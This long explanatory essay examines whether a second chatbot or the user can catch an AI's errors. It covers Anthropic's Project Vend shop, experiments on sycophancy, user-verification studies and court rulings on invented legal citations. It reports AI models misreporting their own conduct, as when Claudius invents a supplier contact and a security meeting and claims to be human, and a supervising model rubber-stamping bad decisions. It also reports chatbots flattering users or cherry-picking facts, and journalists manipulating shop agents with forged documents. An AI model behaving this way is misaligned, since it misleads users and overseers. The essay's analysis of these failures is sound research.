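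The chatbots' habit of agreeing with users makes shared mistakes more likely. An anxious message about a brother often reveals which answer the user hopes for, and both chatbots may lean towards it. Exam questions don't usually reveal a hoped-for answer, so exams don't measure this cause of shared mistakes.

A second chatbot can still help if it asks about something the first one ignored, such as whether the mother had asked her son to pay her bills. The woman may know the answer, or she may ring her mother to find out.

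## Anthropic's shop: one Claude supervising another

In the debate experiments, models exchanged answers for a few rounds before a vote decided the answer. Anthropic ran a longer experiment in its San Francisco lunchroom, where one Claude model ran a small shop and another was later assigned to supervise it. Some of the customers, who were Anthropic employees, tried hard to trick the models.

Running a shop is different from judging someone's beliefs, but the manager, like a second chatbot checking the first, had to decide whether the first model's plans made sense given what customers had told it.

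### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the shop's first month. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a small fridge, some baskets and starting money, and told it to make a profit. They called the shopkeeper Claudius. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

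Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" and later announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

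On 31 March 2025 Claudius described discussing restocking with a Sarah from Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

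The employees were well placed to check Claudius's story because they knew who worked at Andon Labs, and they said plainly that it was wrong. Its instructions also described it as "a digital agent". Claudius still defended its story until it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting at which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real, but Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after giving staff this explanation.

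Claudius returned to normal through another false story. A supervisor who read only its notes would have read that security had solved the problem. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered, and it warns against predicting from this one example that many AI systems will have such crises.

### What the manager approved

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a manager called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says one aim was to stop Claudius from giving out discounts and free goods so readily. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel set up for the two models.

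In one message, Seymour ruled that it must approve all financial decisions and that every price must leave a margin of at least 50%. In the same message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and said $12,287.25 remained, which is $63.55 too low.

Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, nearly nine in ten of the total. That rate alone doesn't prove it was a poor checker, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. The shop's finances are better evidence. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up an item's full price. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have begun to make money despite Seymour.

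The two models also missed the same legal problem. An employee asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract, and Seymour cancelled the deal.

The models didn't need private information to find the problem, because nobody had lied to them about the onions and the law is public. Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This is the most extreme form of the correlated errors that researchers have measured between different companies' models. Claudius had to obey Seymour, its manager, so getting it to follow a refusal was comparatively easy, but Seymour seldom identified a reason to refuse.

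### Two copies alone together

Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Seymour and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrated the business's growth from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The shop operated on two continents, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius called the message "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and repeated the figures in a list, without asking what the infinite pipeline was.

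Anthropic had seen something similar in a more controlled setting. For the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them only an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached cosmic unity or similar spiritual themes, often with profuse thanks, Sanskrit words or blank space. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation.

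The system card calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Claude to do this. The drift also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role, so a task made it less common but did not prevent it. When the copies could end their conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began.

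Anthropic also explained the experiment to Opus 4, showed it the transcripts and asked for its interpretation. Opus 4 had not taken part in the conversations, but it reacted much as the participants had, expressing wonder and concluding that such conversations should continue. It might have been more critical if Anthropic had asked whether the claims in the transcripts were true.

These results appear in a chapter on whether Claude might have experiences that matter morally, and Anthropic asks readers to interpret its findings "with extreme caution". That warning mainly concerns what the conversations reveal about Claude's inner life, if it has one. Readers can count how often the conversations turned spiritual without settling that question, but the cause is harder to establish. One possible explanation is that each copy reads messages much like those it would have written itself, so neither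 is likely to introduce a different point of view. The experiment did not test this.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment with 200 conversations for each of several models. The spiritual language appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Opus 4.6 instead ended up exchanging single emoji in 57% of conversations. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Later training thus removed one kind of drift, but long conversations without a task still tended to end in empty or circular exchanges.

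This limits how much the experiment can show about checking. The copies had no claim to examine, and two people locked in a room with nothing to do might also start talking nonsense. Seymour and Claudius are more relevant because they had sales figures to discuss and a business to run.

### What people told the models

Anthropic's employees could often get their way just by asserting something. During a vote on the future manager's name, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested "Big Dawg", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual head of the business. Anthropic had to take the post back and give it to Seymour.

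Claudius might have avoided this by asking a few of the supposed voters. It also accepted an employee's report that people were stealing from the fridge, and offered that employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A stock count could have shown whether anything was missing.

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had become less interested in tricking Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters persuaded Claudius and Seymour with invented documents and got free goods. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the losses at more than $1,000. The entry's summary is AI-generated and covers trials in offices as well as newsrooms, so the figure is a rough guide to what the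 reporters cost the shop.

A manager that sees only a forged document can do little to detect the forgery. Suppose a reporter shows Claudius a forged letter in which an editor orders free snacks for everyone. Claudius passes it to Seymour, who finds that it is well written and names a real editor. Because both models have examined only the letter, Seymour's approval adds almost no evidence that the editor sent it. To find out, Seymour would have to contact the editor at an address the reporter didn't supply. Another company's model might be more suspicious, but it would also need to contact the editor.

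Osler's argument about users also applies here, since a chatbot that cannot check what it is told tends to build on it. But the shop's customers deliberately deceived the models, whereas a person with a mistaken belief usually gives an honest account. A checker that looks only for signs of dishonesty would miss that person's error.

A newer system, the Andon Labs purchasing agent Vendo, did reject a forged letter. About 25 Fortune journalists tested it in May or June 2026, before a conference in Arizona. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how an editor had Claude write a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. The journalists had also been asking for guns and marijuana, and Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, took the refusal as a reassuring sign that AI systems won't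 readily supply illegal goods. If the request was for something forbidden, though, Vendo could have refused it without noticing the forgery.

### Procedures, tools and the limits of the demonstration

Anthropic thinks clear procedures improved the shop more than Seymour did. In the first phase, Claudius often answered a request for a new product at once, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it had instructions to check both with its research tools first. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

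Some of the new tools made mistakes easier to see. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, so if a customer offered $60 for a metal cube that had cost $80, Claudius could see the loss without judging the customer's story. Claudius could also create payment links and collect money before placing an order. Supplier prices and completed payments do not depend on what a customer says, so these tools gave Claudius the independent information that Seymour mostly lacked.

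Anthropic also didn't let Claudius make payments directly, so Claudius had to consult a person before buying anything. Another AI colleague, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. Anthropic judged it more successful than Seymour, partly because its work was clearly separate from Claudius's. Dividing the work between models seems to have helped more than having one approve the other's decisions.

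This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic upgraded the model, added tools, rewrote the instructions and opened new shops during the experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that customers also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, and Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* suggests that this alone may explain the profits. A better test would run the same shop with and without a manager, and with managers built on different models.

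One company's demonstration can show that a supervising model may approve bad decisions and join in its subordinate's errors, but it can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Anthropic made the models, helped design the trial and chose which incidents to report, although it had little commercial reason to exaggerate Seymour's failures. Better instructions eventually stopped most of the nightly rambling, so some of Seymour's faults came from how Anthropic had set it up.

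Newer models may also supervise better. According to the Mythos Preview system card, testers saw that model notice when a subordinate agent had returned incorrect information, work out why and correct the cause. This is an anecdote from the model's developer, and the card discusses it alongside coding. A supervisor can often check code by running it, but it can't check a customer's story that way.

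By June 2026 Andon Labs was running a shop and cafés in which a lead agent directed others that handled purchasing, customers and deliveries. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson said at the Arizona conference that he doubted people could run the vending machine much better, but he was promoting his own company and gave no comparison. He also said the café in Sweden had passed an inspection by the labour authorities. They are outside the company, but they were checking working conditions, not the agents' honesty or accuracy.

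In the Fortune test, Vendo failed in a more ordinary way. It received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several and recorded items as obtained before it had ordered them. It then bought everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. A lead agent that read Vendo's notes would have believed the items were already there. To catch the error, it would have had to look for the suppliers' order confirmations.

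## The user as judge: a Bayesian model and experiments with people

Seymour approved many of Claudius's mistakes, and a second chatbot may make the same mistakes as the first, so the last check on an answer is often the person who reads it. How well that person judges depends on their reasoning and on what the chatbot has shown them. To isolate the effect of what the chatbot shows, researchers at MIT and the University of Washington simulated a user who reasons perfectly.

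### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, made this user an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In their example she is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but neither she nor the chatbot knows this. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

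1. The user states an opinion, H*, which she picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says "safe" 70% of the time and "dangerous" the other 30%.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, like headlines from the day's news. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety. If they were dangerous, the chance would be 2/5.
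3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

If ρ is the chatbot's claim and H is the state of the world, safe or dangerous, the last two steps are:

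sycophantic reply = the ρ that maximises P(H = H* | ρ)

P(H | ρ) ∝ P(ρ | H) × P(H)

The second line is Bayes' rule. Her new belief in each possibility is proportional to her old belief multiplied by how likely the reply would be if that possibility were true. With these numbers, a report that points to safety multiplies her odds of safety by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and a report that points to danger divides them by 1.5.

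She starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve, she is more than 99% sure and might cancel an appointment. If she becomes that sure within 100 rounds, Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

An impartial chatbot (π = 0) can cause a spiral only through a long run of unrepresentative facts, which happened in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate of spirals was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was. In that case the user learns nothing about vaccines because she only hears her own opinions back, so she is as likely to become certain of the wrong answer as of the right one.

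A few misleading facts make her more likely to say "dangerous", and the chatbot supports her when she does, so she says it more often. This happens even though the simulated chatbot has no goal of persuading her. To test whether this loop mattered, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of her opinion. The random chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero.

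For real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues suggest a π of roughly 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues. This is probably too high. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the models in that test were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. Even the lower figure would raise the rate of spirals in the simulation.

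### Why true facts can mislead

To test whether it would help to stop chatbots from making things up, Chandra's group simulated a sycophant that can only choose which of two true facts to report. Spirals became rarer, but their rate still rose with sycophancy and was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1.

When vaccines are safe, a fact picked at random points to danger 40% of the time. With two facts to choose from, the chatbot has at least one that points to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so in nearly two-thirds of rounds it can truthfully support a user who has just said "dangerous".

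The effect is larger when someone receives a list of selected facts. Suppose a man suspects that his employer is about to close his office. Such suspicions are usually wrong, so he starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. He asks a chatbot, which finds ten true facts that fit his suspicion, such as that the company has stopped hiring, the lease ends next year, and a rival has closed a branch. He thinks each fact is twice as likely if the office is about to close as if it isn't, so each one doubles his odds.

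| Confirming facts | Odds | Probability of closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

The chatbot also found ten facts that are half as likely if the office is closing as if it is staying open, such as a new contract and an order for desks, but left them out. Those facts would have cancelled the ten doublings and returned him to 1%.

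His arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong about how the chatbot selected the facts. If it could have found ten worrying facts about a healthy office, the list is no more likely if the office is closing than if it isn't, and he should have stayed at 1%. He may also be counting the same evidence twice, since the hiring freeze and a cancelled party could both come from one budget cut. This chatbot has plenty of information that did not come from the user, but it fails as a check because it leaves out whatever contradicts him.

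### Warning the user

The second remedy is to warn users that chatbots may flatter them. In the simulation, the warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but she doesn't know π, which is how often this chatbot picks them that way. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and learns about π and about vaccines at the same time. If the chatbot's claims keep matching whatever she last said, she concludes that it is sycophantic and gives its claims less weight.

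Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but became less common from 0.6 upwards, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. A user who spots it still doesn't learn the truth, and her belief stays near 50% because she no longer has a source she can trust.

Probability theory limits how often the warned user can go badly wrong. If she starts at even odds and her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she will become 99% sure of the false answer in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small rates matter when a chatbot has a billion users. Real users also know far less about a chatbot's strategy than the user in the model does, and the limit doesn't hold for someone whose assumptions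 are wrong.

Combining the remedies did not remove the problem either. With a warned user and a truthful sycophant, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful sycophant misled the warned user more often than the chatbots that made things up, probably because selective reporting of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

### How real people differ from the simulated user

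The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues regard her as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that limit applies only to people who also have no other source. The man worried about his office could ask the building manager about the lease, and might then do better than a perfect reasoner who has only the chatbot.

She also starts at even odds, whereas most people would at first find a claim like Brooks's unlikely. Someone who gave the false answer only a 1% chance would need a lead of 23 misleading reports, instead of twelve, to become 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger starting belief in the truth lowers all the rates, though the differences between the chatbots stay much the same.

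Another assumption is that she states her opinion in every round. A neutral question gives a flattering chatbot less opinion to agree with, and Brooks got his most useful answer from Gemini by asking one. But people may not think to do this. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people typed narrow queries into search engines, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of the fairer "caffeine health effects", and did not notice the bias.

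Real people can also do worse than the model predicts, because they may enjoy the flattery or be too ill to weigh evidence. In studies that Chandra's group reviewed, some users who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, but others accepted it, and one described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Brooks also suspected flattery but carried on for a while. The simulation can explain how a careful person might be misled, but its rates can't be used to estimate how many people will be misled.

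### Looking for a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths studied the same kind of selection with a slightly different model and then tested it on people. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from some first evidence, d₀, and tells it to a chatbot, which replies with an example, d₁, chosen to fit. If the user treats the example as a fair sample of the world, then on average:

E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀)

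Here h is any hypothesis and E is the average over many users. If 30% of users favoured the right hypothesis before the chat, about 30% will favour it afterwards, so the group has learned nothing. But each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with as they see more examples.

In the experiment, 557 people recruited online tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with help from GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people would guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the model gave them another set, and the researchers varied how it chose the set. For the guess "increases by 2", it could offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't, though both follow the real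 rule.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants who used the default GPT-5.1 did about as badly as those whose version was told to confirm their guesses. A fifth group used a version told to praise them and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

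Participants with the ordinary chatbot usually ended up wrong and slightly more confident than before. Most participants who saw random examples also failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they had reason to keep looking.

More participants dropped out of the random group than any other, but too few to explain a fivefold difference. The difference in discovery rates between participants shown examples that fitted their guess and those shown examples that contradicted it could be due to chance. Participants also relied on the chatbot for examples, whereas those in the psychologist Peter Wason's original 1960 task proposed their own. Wason's participants mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess, however, which limited how much this freedom helped them.

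Number puzzles are low-stakes, and few people feel strongly about them. Batista and Griffiths also point out that going along with the user's ideas is often right in creative work. A novelist who asks for more scenes like the last one, for example, doesn't want counterexamples.

### Advice about quarrels and politics

People have strong feelings about their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong in a dispute, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

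In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up one version to endorse what the participant had done and another to disapprove. Afterwards, participants who talked to the endorsing version felt more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point (10%). The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imaginary dispute.

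Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imaginary disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

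Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users are aware that models flatter (Stanford, 2026). If so, the warning in Chandra's simulation has already partly reached the public, and general awareness of flattery may not be enough to protect people in a particular conversation.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the endorsing version and how much from the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Nobody established who had been right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, in which people's views might shift. So a participant who felt more justified after the chat was not necessarily wrong.

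Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found similar results for politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, they had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while the ones that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants who had talked to agreeable chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

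Rathje's group traced the change in political views mainly to one-sided facts, while validation mostly explained why people enjoyed the conversations. That fits the office closure example, in which a list of true facts misleads the user without any praise. The study is a preprint, as PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* notes.

Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who choose a second chatbot because it seems fair may therefore pick one that agrees with them. More encouragingly, the disagreeable chatbots made participants less certain despite seeming biased, although participants would probably not have chosen to use them.

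### How often people check

A user can make up for a one-sided chatbot by checking other sources, but many don't. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated how much they double-checked AI answers at an average of 3.41, slightly above the middle of the scale. They most often searched online, read the sources the chatbot gave or looked at what other internet users had said.

Those are self-reports. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) instead recorded what users did with chatbots' references, and found that they opened few of them. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

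Averages hide large differences in how often people check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants six questions and let them consult the chatbot, its links or other websites. Eighty-two people looked at other websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. The researchers conclude that checking is largely a personal habit. If so, a design that relies on users to check will work well for some people and hardly at all for others.

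Checking an answer within the same chat can also give false reassurance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study in which people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, found that participants changed their answers after further interaction in only 3 of 47 cases. Some grew more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, although Ding's students found that a model's repeated answers are often wrong.

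### What people do when advisers disagree

Brooks had to choose between two chatbots that contradicted each other. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied a simpler version of that problem with 348 people in Japan. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether the person described earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They then saw predictions from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. The advisers were simple statistical programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

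People gave better final answers with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and on dating, but there was no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were no better than three. The next table shows how people with three advisers responded when their own first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Kept a right answer: all three against | Kept a right answer: two against | Adopted the right answer: all three for | Adopted the right answer: two for |
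| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one adviser disagreed with the others, people were much more likely to stick to a right answer, but also more likely to stick to a wrong one. Dissent made them more independent but not much better at telling which side was right. In these cases, where people initially disagreed with the advisers, they finished with the right answer only about half the time, whether or not the advisers were unanimous.

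When five advisers split three to two, people's final answers were not significantly better than their first ones. Some participants said that disagreement confused them. A person who gets different answers from two chatbots has no majority to follow.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a related problem with a single AI that combined two assessments, one from an image and one from a list of attributes. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement did not indicate that its advice was more likely to be right. People still overrode its wrong advice less often when the assessments agreed (31.2%) than when they conflicted (46.5%). The researchers conclude that seeing agreement discourages people from correcting the AI, while seeing conflict does not make them correct it more.

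The older paper *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports more encouraging results for people who decide when to ask for a second opinion. Participants who could request one from other people relied less on an AI's wrong advice and were no more likely to reject its good advice. The researchers suspect that people asked more often when the AI was wrong. But the benefit appeared only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, and all these studies used tasks with known answers.

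### Why the decision may still belong to the user

A chatbot that overruled users would often know less than they do, even though these experiments make users look like poor judges. For example, the woman who is suspicious of her brother knows from decades of experience how he handles money, and she can ask to see the bank statements.

A chatbot that readily disagrees can also be wrong. The researchers instructed Cheng's disapproving chatbot to take that position, so it would have pushed even a badly treated participant towards an apology. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues decline to define ideal behaviour for a model because it will vary between individuals, contexts and cultures. In Costello's experiments, GPT-4o argued people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, which is another reason to be wary of making a chatbot the final judge.

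Even an accurate system would wrongly overrule many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a chatbot recognised 95% of them and wrongly suspected 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would identify 665 people and wrongly suspect about 9,990, so it would be wrong about roughly 94% of the people it suspected. That does little harm if the chatbot only asks a question, but a great deal if it treats everyone it suspects as deluded.

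A user's words may not reveal what they believe, either. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind a statement such as "ChatGPT is conscious", ranging from pretence and imaginative play to ordinary belief and delusion. A chatbot that corrected every such statement would interrupt many people who were only playing.

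Peters also holds users partly responsible for what they believe. He argues that many people who seriously attribute consciousness to chatbots are blameworthy because they go beyond the evidence and expert opinion, though he excuses some whose belief brings them knowledge they could not have gained otherwise. Chandra and colleagues warn against blaming spirals on lazy or irrational thinking, since even the perfect reasoner in their model was vulnerable. Both can be right about different people. It is fair to expect users to look up what experts think about machine consciousness, but less fair to expect them to notice ten facts that a chatbot left out.

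Some people temporarily cannot judge at all, and doctors have a procedure for them. Doctors found that Shah and Morrin's manic patient lacked the capacity to decide about admission. They detained him under a section of English law that allows up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment, and ended the detention when he improved. Later, in a private hospital, he stopped taking his antipsychotic against medical advice. The doctors judged that he had the capacity to refuse it, so they respected his decision. He recovered over the following weeks without it.

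The doctors who overruled him had examined him in person and talked to his partner and a friend, and the law limited how long they could hold him. A chatbot would have had only his messages, in which he described a spiritual awakening.

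## Courts and regulators on who must check

Amir Mostafavi, a California lawyer, drafted two appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He then filed the new versions without reading them. The opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and the AI tools had invented 21 of them.

The California Court of Appeal published its decision in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) to warn other lawyers, although the appeal was otherwise too ordinary for the judges to normally do so.

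### A lawyer's second opinions

Mostafavi's client, Sylvia Noland, was suing the owners of two properties over unpaid wages and commission. A judge had ruled against her without a trial. On appeal, Mostafavi argued that the judge should not have considered the owners' second request for such a ruling, an argument contrary to a 2005 decision of California's highest court. In his brief, he quoted a 2011 case, *Schimmel v. Levin*, as holding that nobody may repeat such a request, even if a judge turned down the first on procedural grounds. *Schimmel* is a real case, but it never mentions the procedure.

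The judges cite another court's observation that AI tools are more likely to invent cases when few or no real ones support what the user wants. If that is right, invented cases will be most common where a lawyer's argument is weakest and the lawyer most wants support.

James Mixon, a managing attorney at the court, names the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* and writes that they amplified each other's fabrications. This is his own reading, as the judges did not record what Mostafavi asked the other chatbots or how they replied. The chatbots may have missed the fabrications, as models that share errors could easily do, added new ones, or even raised doubts that Mostafavi overlooked. Mixon's conclusion that "AI cannot verify AI" is also too broad, since a chatbot with access to a case database could look up each quotation.

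The owners' lawyers apparently did not notice the false quotations either until the court asked Mostafavi to explain them. The court found them by looking for the cases he had cited and checking whether the quotations were in them. This took a lot of time but no special insight.

Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent cases, and he called the errors isolated. The judges accepted that he had not meant to deceive them but rejected both excuses. The press had covered the problem for years, and the State Bar had told lawyers in November 2023 to review and correct what AI produced. The judges ordered him to pay the court $10,000 and send his client a copy of the opinion, and they had the clerk notify the State Bar.

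The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with a lawyer using AI. But a lawyer must check every citation, as he would an intern's work, and "cannot delegate that role to AI", they wrote, quoting a federal court in Florida. On this view, it doesn't matter how many chatbots Mostafavi consulted or how good they were.

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, had made an even weaker check. He asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and it said yes. Mostafavi consulted systems that had not written the text, but neither lawyer looked the cases up. The court in *Mata* fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

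### Why an ordinary user is in a different position

At the end of the *Noland* opinion, the judges write that people outside the courts also believe and repeat what AI invents, and that "We all must guard against those instances." This is sensible advice, but it does not create a legal duty for everyone who uses a chatbot.

A lawyer has to check because other people depend on him. Noland seems not to have known about the fabrications, yet she lost her appeal and the court awarded the owners their costs. She would probably have lost even with genuine citations, since her arguments had no merit, but she was entitled to a lawyer who had read the cases. Someone who asks a chatbot whether his own invention works has not promised anyone that he will check the answer.

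Lawyers also have the training and databases to check a citation. Allan Brooks could not check ChatGPT's claims about encryption himself, and the experts who could have done so rarely answered him. It is much harder to blame someone for failing to make a check he was unable to make.

The ruling in *Noland* also leaves open what OpenAI might owe, because the judges had to decide only whether Mostafavi had done his job as a lawyer. Similarly, a surgeon must inspect a scalpel before an operation, but the manufacturer may still have to pay if the blade snaps.

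### When warnings protect the company

The journalist Frederick Riehl checked what ChatGPT told him about a lawsuit he was researching for AmmoLand, a website about guns. He had asked it to summarise the complaint, and it falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the lawsuit as apparently the first of its kind.

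Cason found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that she also relied on Riehl's admission that he had not believed the summary. The admission matters because a false accusation does little damage to a man's reputation if its only reader disbelieves it.

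In this case, the user's own judgment worked. The ruling doesn't settle what happens when a user ignores the warning, believes the answer and is harmed himself. Other courts also don't have to follow a trial judge in Georgia.

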